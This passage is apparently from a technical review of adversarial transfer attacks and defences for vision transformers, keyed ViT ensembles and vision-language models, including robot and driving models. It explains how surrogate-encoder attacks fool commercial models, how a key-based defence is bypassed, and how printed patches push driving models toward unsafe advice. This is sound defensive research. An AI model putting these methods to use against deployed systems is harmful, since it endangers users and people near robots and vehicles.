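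Unlike DiffPure, this system removes all the noise in a single step. Carlini and colleagues found that the full backward process produces sharper images but invents details, sometimes from the wrong class. Classifiers did better on the blurrier one-step version. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested more elaborate denoising with the same kind of BEiT model and likewise found that extra steps add variation that lowers clean accuracy. Its method can denoise each noisy copy several times and take a vote. Using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

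Training on denoised images seems to matter more to the good results than the transformer architecture. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-B/16 behind the denoiser had 63.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 55.7% for a Wide-ResNet, though the ViT had been pretrained on a much larger dataset. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to the ViT's greater tolerance of the changes that noising and denoising leave behind. But after both models had trained briefly on denoised images, the gap shrank to 65.5% against 63.8%, and at a radius of 1 the Wide-ResNet was slightly ahead.

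Hedayatnia and colleagues take this idea further. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as $\tilde{z}$ when it was really $z$, the denoised image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\,(z - \tilde{z})$$

so any mistake reaches the classifier, and it grows with the amount of noise. Their method searches for noise that makes the denoised image as misleading as possible, using steps like those of PGD, and trains the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where their classifier was BEiT-v2. The price is that the classifier needs training again, which the original method avoided.

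Certification also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. At the 1.5 seconds they report for denoising and classifying each copy, certifying one image would take about four hours on a single graphics processor. Classifying an image without calculating its certified radius needs perhaps ten copies.

### How far the guarantee falls short of transfer budgets

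The certificates limit the total length of a perturbation, whereas most transfer tests limit the change to each value. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255, the ℓ2 length is

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

and at 16/255 it is about 24.3. The largest radius in the table is 3, and the system certifies only 13.1% of images at that distance.

Neither more noise nor more copies is a practical way to certify a radius of 6.1. With 10,000 noisy copies, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.9, even if every copy got the same label, and BEiT already misclassifies 40% of unaltered images at $\sigma$ = 1. Keeping $\sigma$ at 1 would require more than ten billion copies, all with the same label.

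By the same calculation, a certified radius of 0.5 protects against any change of up to about 0.33/255 on every value, which is less than one colour level. It covers changes of 4/255 only if the attacker alters at most about 1,000 of the 150,528 values. A radius of 3 corresponds to just under 2/255 on every value.

A smoothed classifier may still resist attacks outside its certified radius, because the guarantee is based on the worst possible direction, which transfer attacks rarely find. In the February benchmark, a smoothed classifier's error at 16/255 was 26.2% under I-FGSM, 27.4% with momentum and 41.2% under MEF. The weakest attacks gave such similar error rates that most of those errors would probably have occurred without an attack.

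OPS raised the error to 69.4%. If the clean error was about 26%, OPS caused errors on 59% of the images that the model had classified correctly, compared with about 88% for DiffPure by the same calculation. The older and simpler defence was therefore more robust to the strongest attack, though it was much less accurate on clean images. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations this large, so it doesn't explain either result.

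### Certificates against patches

A different kind of guarantee covers attackers who can change a small region of an image as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. ViTs are well suited to defences with this guarantee because they can skip patches. One such defence uses the ViT to classify one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, skipping patches entirely outside it, and then takes a vote over all strip positions.

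A sticker $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m + b - 1$ strips of width $b$. In the worst case, each of those strips switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if it leads by more than $2(m + b - 1)$ votes. A 32-pixel sticker touches at most 50 of 224 strips when the strips are 19 pixels wide, so a lead of more than 100 votes is enough.

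As with smoothing, this guarantee holds whichever surrogate the attacker used to design the sticker. But a typical transfer attack changes pixels across the whole image, affecting every strip, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

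## Transformers trained on images scrambled with a secret key

A defender can also scramble every image with a secret key and train the model on the scrambled images. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, fine-tune several ViTs, each with its own key, and average the predictions of a randomly selected subset. The ensemble had 76.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but the attacker in that test had none of the keys, and the study didn't test attacks built on other models. Related experiments on single keyed ViTs suggest that the defence can stop most transferred attacks or almost none, depending on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

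### How the scrambling works

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) developed the scrambling for CNNs in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*. The defender cuts an image into square blocks and rearranges the values inside each block in an order that the key determines. For example, the key (3, 1, 4, 2) turns a block with the values (10, 20, 30, 40) into (30, 10, 40, 20). Every block gets the same rearrangement and stays in its place. The key mixes the three colours as well as the positions, so it rearranges all 768 values in a colour block 16 pixels on a side.

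This suits a ViT if the blocks match its patches. Let $b$ be the values of a patch and $E$ the learned matrix that embeds it. Scrambling turns $b$ into $Pb$, where $P$ is the matrix that reorders the values. If training changes the learned matrix to $E' = EP^\top$, then

$$E'(Pb) = EP^\top P b = Eb$$

and the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received without scrambling. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Isotropic Network* (2022) describes this kind of adjustment as the ideal result of training. A CNN's filters slide across block boundaries, so it has no such simple way to adapt. In tests by AprilPyone and Kiya on CIFAR-10, shuffling 16-pixel blocks cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 95.45% to 76.22%.

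With the same block size, a single keyed ViT in the 2024 study had 97.69% clean accuracy, compared with 99.03% for an ordinary one. However, Iijima and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels on a side, so each block was only about 2.3 original pixels wide. On ImageNet, a harder test, a keyed ViT-B/16 in another study had 82.02% clean accuracy, compared with 85.10% for the original.

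If training found exactly the solution in this equation, the keyed model would give the same answer as an unscrambled ViT for every image, including adversarial ones. Scrambling moves a perturbation along with the rest of the image without removing or shrinking it, so the key helps against transfer only if training with it produces a model with different weaknesses.

### How the ensemble answers

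Iijima and colleagues start with a public ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tune a copy for each key. When a user submits an ordinary image, the provider scrambles it once with each key and gives each version to the matching model. The provider then picks at least three of the outputs at random and averages them. With four models, there are five possible selections, since the provider can use any of the four groups of three or all four outputs.

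They expect attacks to transfer poorly because Mahmood and colleagues found weak transfer between CNNs and ViTs, and Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, found weak transfer between models with different keys. But all the keyed models in the second study were ResNet-18s, so it provides little evidence about keyed ViTs.

### White-box and query results

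The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, and Square is its query attack. The "fixed" ensembles always average all their members.

| Model | Clean | APGD, no keys | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ViT | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, one keyed ViT | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed ensemble of four | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
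| CIFAR-10, random ensemble of four | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| CIFAR-10, random ensemble of five | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |
| ImageNet, fixed ensemble of four | 79.82% | 79.83% | 7.37% | 7.37% |
| ImageNet, random ensemble of four | 79.75% | 79.76% | 67.01% | 66.33% |

APGD had practically no effect on any of the ensembles, which suggests that its gradients were useless. The defence is meant to do this. Aprilpyone and Kiya (2021) say in the journal version of their paper that it obfuscates gradients for anyone without the key. The AutoAttack column therefore measures little more than resistance to Square.

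Iijima and colleagues also compare these scores with those of the leading models on RobustBench, and the ensemble scores higher on both datasets. The RobustBench models are adversarially trained and have to resist an attacker who knows everything about them. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledge in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* that this makes it unfair to compare keyed models directly with adversarially trained ones.

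Random selection helps a lot against Square, but as with the ensemble of a ViT and a CNN, an attacker could probably undo much of this benefit by repeating each query many times and averaging the confidence scores. If every member is equally likely to be selected, the average approaches the output of the fixed ensemble, which Square defeats almost completely. The study didn't test this.

### If a key leaks

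The ensemble can stay accurate after one key leaks. With four members on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under APGD was 98.22% when the attacker had no keys, 95.65% with one key, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. An earlier report, *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), shows that random selection also helps somewhat after two keys leak. The attack succeeded on 71.74% of images against the random ensemble, compared with 97.25% against the fixed one.

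In the ensemble study, an attacker with one leaked key could compute useful gradients for one member, but the resulting images rarely fooled the ensemble as a whole. This is the closest the study comes to a transfer test. It suggests that attacks transfer weakly between keyed ViTs, but it doesn't measure that transfer, because at least two unaffected members took part in every answer and could outvote the compromised one.

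An intruder who finds one key would probably find the rest, because the server needs all of them to answer a query. Replacing a key also requires fine-tuning a model again. MaungMaung and colleagues report that this took about 15 hours on four A100 GPUs for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

### Transfer from public models and guessed keys

An attacker who knows the method can choose a key, train a surrogate with it and hope it shares the target's weaknesses. Results on CNNs are mixed about how well this works. The table shows the success rate of APGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting only images that both models classified correctly. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) provides the results for ConvMixer, a CNN that starts by embedding patches, as a ViT does.

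| Keyed target | Surrogate without scrambling | Surrogate with a different key |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 4-pixel blocks | 99.29% | 25.84% |
| ConvMixer, 16-pixel blocks | 71.13% | 94.61% |

Using a different key greatly weakened the attack on ResNet-18 but gave ConvMixer almost no protection. Larger blocks helped ResNet-18 against attacks from the unscrambled surrogate, whose success rate fell to 56.04% with 16-pixel blocks. The ConvMixer result is more worrying for the ensemble because ConvMixer processes images in patches, as a ViT does.

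MaungMaung and colleagues tested keyed ViTs on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They ran AutoAttack on the public ViT-B/16 and on a surrogate fine-tuned with a guessed key, then fed the resulting adversarial images to the keyed target. They fine-tuned some models fully and others with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

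| Fine-tuning | Block size | Clean accuracy | Attack from public ViT | Attack from guessed-key ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full | 8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| Full | 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The fully fine-tuned models resisted the attacks very well. With 16-pixel blocks, the size used in the ensemble, the attack from the public ViT lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, and the guessed-key attack lowered it slightly less.

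With LoRA, the guessed-key attack reduced accuracy to 51.56% with 4-pixel blocks and to 0.73% with 16-pixel blocks, although the true key was equally secret in both cases. A secret key alone therefore doesn't prevent transfer. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the LoRA version of the patch embedding doesn't fully capture the scrambling. One possible reason is that, at the setting they used, LoRA can add only 16 new patterns for reading each patch. If training produces similar broad colour patterns whatever the key, models with different keys would be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

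The good results for full fine-tuning may also depend on the attack. AutoAttack is designed to fool the model it runs on. The test did not include attacks designed for transfer, such as OPS, and used only one surrogate at a time.

Averaging over several guessed keys could help the attacker. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) tested a ConvMixer defence that picked one of five secret keys at random for each image. At the same budget on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 8.46% of images with one guessed key and 14.77% with five. These rates are low, but they were still rising with the number of guessed keys, and there is no similar test on the ViT ensemble.

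### Getting around the key

The number of possible keys offers less security than it seems to, even though an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the right one. A 768-value block has 768! possible orders, a number with almost 1,900 digits. AprilPyone and Kiya tried searching for the key, averaging gradients over 30 guessed keys, and training a surrogate model with a guessed key. Against a ResNet-18 with shuffled 4-pixel blocks, none of these attacks succeeded on more than 5.07% of images.

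An independent group at DeepMind then broke block shuffling without looking for the key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, assumed that the attacker had the classifier's weights and training data. The attacker places a new trainable function $h_\psi$ in front of the frozen classifier $f$ and trains it on ordinary images:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L\big(f(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

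The new function learns to turn ordinary images into inputs that the classifier can process correctly, so it doesn't have to reproduce the scrambling. The attacker can then compute useful gradients through $h_\psi$ and $f$, and send the resulting adversarial images to the real system. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier with block shuffling from 96.98% to 0%. In their paper on multiple patch embeddings, MaungMaung and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defence.

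Rusu and colleagues didn't test a ViT, but the bypass might be even easier on one. One 768 × 768 matrix per ensemble member would be enough to replace the scrambling, as the patch embedding equation shows. Iijima and colleagues say their ensemble should resist attackers who know the weights but not the keys, yet their preprint reports no test of this bypass. Its white-box scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

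The bypass needs the target's weights, so a pure transfer attacker can't use it. They might do better with an adversarially trained surrogate than with a copy of the defence. Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence, LINAC, which uses a secret random seed to re-encode each image. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.08%. At 8/255, its accuracy was 81.91% under attacks from an ordinary model and 75.64% under attacks from ten guessed-key copies combined. Attacks from a single model with ℓ2 adversarial training lowered it to 39.20%. This result may not carry over to block shuffling, which works differently, but it shows that guessed-key surrogates alone are an inadequate test.

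### The missing independent test

There seems to be no independent evaluation of the ViT ensemble, even from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use block-wise encryption with transformers, but often for privacy. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies each patch by an encryption matrix instead of shuffling its values. Success at privacy-preserving object detection wouldn't show that the method stops adversarial examples.

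A proper transfer test would take a manageable amount of compute. The attacker could fine-tune four ViTs with guessed keys, add a public adversarially trained ViT, and run OPS on all five together at 4/255 and 16/255. Fine-tuning each keyed ViT on ImageNet would take about 60 GPU-hours, based on the timings MaungMaung and colleagues report. The test should include an ensemble of ordinary ViTs, fine-tuned separately without keys, to separate any robustness due to the keys from robustness due to averaging several models.

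## Transformer image encoders inside vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In most of these models, an image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the image into vectors, a projector converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. Many developers start from a public encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, both trained to match images with captions. An attacker can download the same encoder, or a closely related one, and use it to make adversarial images without access to the finished model.

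Transferred adversarial images have misled both open and commercial vision-language models, and JPEG compression and purification stopped only some of these attacks. Image encoders trained on adversarial images resist them better, but attacks also transfer between those encoders.

### Success rates on open and commercial models

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Eight models described each photograph in one sentence, and a separate model judged whether the description fitted the original. The table shows the share of descriptions it rejected.

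| Model | Image encoder | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.6% | 74.4% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 28.3% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own ViT | 39.0% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 16.6% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
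| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not public | 12.4% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

The paper gives averages of 43.25% without a defence, 29.39% with JPEG and 25.83% with DiffPure. The first two don't match its own rows, which average 42.0% and 28.9%.

The two models that use the same encoder as the surrogate were the easiest to fool, but the gap between them shows that the rest of the model affects vulnerability too. OpenFlamingo also misclassified far more unaltered CIFAR-10 images than LLaVA did (54.0% versus 7.2%).

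The table counts every rejected description, including any the judge would have rejected without an attack. The paper doesn't report how many of those there were, so it's hard to tell how well the defences work. If the judge would have rejected 5% of GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions, JPEG removed about 70% of the attack's effect, rather than the 49% calculated from the raw figures.

The low figures for the commercial models also depend on the task. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.2% to 32.0% and Gemini's from 8.0% to 31.8%. On questions about text in photographs, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 19.4% to 43.0% and Gemini's from 17.2% to 38.0%. Excluding images the models got wrong without the attack, it succeeded on 25% to 31% of the images in these four tests. A one-sentence description can probably still be acceptable when the model has misread a detail.

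The attack was much more effective when Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders together and added random resizing. The judge then rejected 80.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions, 66.8% of Gemini's and 81.7% of those from GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 with a single surrogate brought the rejection rate for GPT-4o and Gemini to only about 20%.

The 8/255 in these tests is an average over the image, not a limit on each value. The attack makes larger changes to the parts that a caption mentions. By the paper's formula, if those parts evenly covered a quarter of the image, values there could change by about 27/255. But an older attack that kept to the usual per-value limit reached 58.5% to 64.3% on the three commercial models in the stronger setting, so uneven budgets explain only a small part of the danger.

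The paper reports no defence against this stronger attack. JPEG and DiffPure would probably help less against it, because attacks that average over altered copies of an image often still work after filtering, as SIA did against JPEG in the dithering study.

Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 altered chest X-rays. They count any wrong diagnosis as a successful attack and don't give the error rate on unaltered X-rays, so it is hard to tell how much harm the attack did.

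### Encoders trained to resist attacks

A developer can replace CLIP with a version fine-tuned on adversarial images. TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP all add an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ to each training image $x$, but they train the encoder $\phi$ on different losses.

TeCoA uses labelled images. It compares the adversarial image with the text embedding $t_k$ of every class name and minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_y)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_k)/\tau\right)}$$

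where $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. This pulls the adversarial image towards the right name and away from the others.

FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_0$, and minimises

$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

so the new encoder should give an adversarial image the same features that CLIP gave the clean one. Sim-CLIP also works without labels, but compares the clean and adversarial images using the encoder it is training. It minimises $-\cos(\phi(x+\delta), \phi(x))$, holding one side fixed at a time so that the encoder can't succeed by giving every image the same features.

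A language model trained on CLIP's features can use a FARE encoder without retraining, because FARE's features stay similar to CLIP's. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this similarity also limits how robust the encoder can become. They compared several encoders inside LLaVA under white-box attacks. Caption scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. "Strongest" means a combination of attacks at 8/255.

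| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, strongest | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 9.58 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 14.04% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 55.00 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 30.93% | 14.19% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 49.39 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 28.00% | 13.12% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.33 | 36.55 | 7.26 | 36.60% | 26.12% | 10.12% |
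| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 81.50 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 43.01% | 25.92% |

FARE and Sim-CLIP protect well against moderate attacks but much less against the strongest attack. They also lose fine detail. On questions about text in images, accuracy without an attack fell from 42.86% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 24.86% with Sim-CLIP. Both also made LLaVA more likely to misjudge whether an object was in the picture.

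AdvXLCLIP-L was the best compromise in the table. Its developers trained it on adversarial images from the start, using a very large set of captioned web images. The ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet did poorly even on clean images, so a robust classifier doesn't necessarily make a good encoder for a language model. However, Malik and colleagues had to train LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP-L, whereas FARE can simply replace CLIP.

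With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, training the projector and language model on adversarial images raised question-answering accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strongest attack stayed at about zero. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder whose features an attacker can change almost at will.

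### Transfer between robust encoders

Wang and colleagues (July 2026) put CLIP, FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP into LLaVA in turn, keeping the projector and language model the same. They attacked each version with plain PGD at 4/255, using 500 questions that every version had answered correctly. The rows show the encoder used to build the attack, and the columns show the target.

| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | Sim-CLIP |
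|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Switching from CLIP to any of the robust encoders blocked almost every attack built on CLIP. But an attacker who guesses that the target uses a robust encoder can download one and build attacks on it. Attacks transferred between FARE and Sim-CLIP were 86% to 91% as successful as white-box attacks on the same target. When TeCoA was the surrogate or the target, the figure was 43% to 51%.

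All four encoders are versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, so their design and common origin don't explain these differences, but their training objectives may. FARE and Sim-CLIP both match the features of clean and adversarial images, while TeCoA learns from class names. The differences also fit the results for robust classifiers, where attacks transferred better from other robust models than from standard ones.

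The attack was fairly weak, so the low percentages don't show that the robust encoders are safe. Even with full access, it fooled the CLIP version on only 35.0% of questions. In tests by Malik and colleagues, a stronger attack at the same budget eliminated about 62% of the CLIP version's correct answers on questions from the same collection, and about 39% of the FARE version's. The two studies used different image sizes and scoring, but the gap is large enough that stronger attacks might also transfer at higher rates than the July figures.

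### Adding noise to each image

A defence that takes less computation is to add random noise to each image before an ordinary CLIP encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. The noise partly undid the attack's effect on the image features, raising the average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise could do less for their most robust model, where the similarity was already about 0.95.

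They call this a black-box defence, but their attacker had the model's weights and lacked only the noise. The benefit remained when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, using a noise range that covered the defence's. It did not extend to what they call fully white-box adaptive attackers, though they don't explain in the main text what these attackers do beyond averaging.

A pure transfer attacker knows less than the attacker in this test, so the result is encouraging. Still, noise may not stop attacks such as OPS, which got past DiffPure on most images. Testing noise against the three-encoder attack on commercial models would be more informative about deployed systems than another white-box test of LLaVA.

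### Visible patches on robots and cars

Studies of robots and cars mostly use visible patches, which an attacker could print and place in front of a camera. These patches can change pixels by more than a limit such as 4/255, so filters that remove faint patterns may do little against them. The certified patch defences described earlier are for classifiers. A patch can also cause failures by hiding part of the scene, so tests need to include a random patch for comparison.

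*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that control robot arms. Developers usually make such models by fine-tuning a public vision-language model, the "ancestor" that the attack exploits. The patches covered 5% of the camera image and appeared at random positions. The table shows how often OpenVLA, one of these models, completed its tasks in simulation.

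| Patch | Relation to OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8% |
| Random noise | – | 49.0% |
| Built on PaliGemma | Different language model, partly similar encoder | 48.7% |
| Built on LLaVA | Same base language model, different encoder | 43.8% |
| Built on Prismatic | Direct ancestor | 33.2% |

More than half of the total drop came from the presence of a patch, whatever its content. Compared with random noise, the patch from the direct ancestor increased the drop by 15.8 percentage points, the one from LLaVA by 5.2 points and the one from PaliGemma by 0.3 points. The attacker didn't need pictures of the target's tasks, since patches built with photographs of other robots worked about as well.

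UniVLA, another model descended from Prismatic, was also vulnerable, completing 46.0% of tasks with the ancestor's patch and 67.6% with random noise. But π0.5, which descends from PaliGemma, completed 93.6% with its ancestor's patches and 94.6% with random ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that π0.5's training changed much of what it inherited, or that its method of refining each movement in several steps smooths out the disturbance. It may also cope better with a partly hidden view, since random patches lowered its success rate by only two percentage points, compared with almost twenty for OpenVLA.

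Patches built on OpenVLA, which has a different base model from π0.5, harmed π0.5 more than patches built on PaliGemma did, lowering its success rate to between 82.9% and 87.7%. The OpenVLA patches came from a white-box attack that targeted the robot's movements rather than its vision, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that two robot models can share weaknesses that attacks on their base models don't expose.

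Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, put patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. They made each patch by repeatedly querying one driving model, then tested it on two others. The table shows how often the bus-shelter patches led a model to recommend driving on towards a pedestrian.

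| Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both have CLIP-based encoders. The table doesn't support this, since LeapVAD's patch fooled OmniDrive more often than it fooled Dolphins or even LeapVAD itself. They missed this because of an apparent calculation error. They define the transfer rate as success on the target divided by success on the source, which gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, for LeapVAD to OmniDrive. The printed value is 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's 84.4. The highway results contain the same error.

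OmniDrive's encoder also comes from EVA-CLIP, a CLIP-style model, so the study has no clearly unrelated model for comparison. Each result comes from only five simulated drives, and the paper reports neither a random-patch test nor how often the models gave the unsafe advice with no patch. The high rates are concerning, but they can't show how much of the danger comes from transfer. Combining the models' predictions reduced attack success by 8.3 to 15.2 points, but most attacks still worked.

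### Does lineage predict transfer?

For small perturbations, the best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who attacked LLaVA at 8/255 using images built on four ViT encoders. The attack succeeded on 55.4% of images with LLaVA's own CLIP ViT-L/14, 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The gaps between these rates suggest that a shared ViT design is not enough for an attack to transfer well.

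Their attack uses captions, which could put DINOv2 at a disadvantage. The differences were smaller with an older attack that uses only image features. The exact encoder was still clearly the best surrogate at 38.4%, followed by SigLIP at 24.6%, the smaller CLIP at 21.0% and DINOv2 at 16.4%. How an encoder was trained may therefore matter as much as who trained it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute weak transfer to models attending to different parts of an image. They compared the most important 20% of patches for LLaVA and for CLIP ViT-L/14, and found that of the patches on at least one list, 11.2% were on both. Two random selections would give about 11.1%. Yet CLIP ViT-L/14 was the best surrogate for LLaVA, so this overlap doesn't predict which surrogate will work.

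Lineage seems to predict whether an attack will transfer better than the broad choice of architecture does, but only if the target still processes images much as its ancestor did. OpenVLA apparently does, while π0.5 may not. Fine-tuning can quickly make lineage a poor predictor. The robust encoders have the same design and starting weights as CLIP, yet attacks built on CLIP almost never fooled them.

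A developer who builds on a public model should therefore test the finished system with attacks made on that model. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping one set of test patches for each public model, which developers could reuse for every system derived from it. Not disclosing which public model was used may help a little, but only a few encoders are popular, and an attacker can combine several. The three-encoder attack worked on commercial models whose encoders aren't public.

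None of these studies directly compares the effects of shared training and shared architecture. CLIP would make this comparison easy, because OpenAI also released ResNet versions trained on the same kind of captioned images. Researchers could attack LLaVA from a CLIP ResNet and from a ViT trained only on ImageNet labels, using the same attack on image features. If the CLIP ResNet were the better surrogate, shared training would matter more than shared architecture, and replacing a CNN with a ViT would offer little protection when both learned from the same data.
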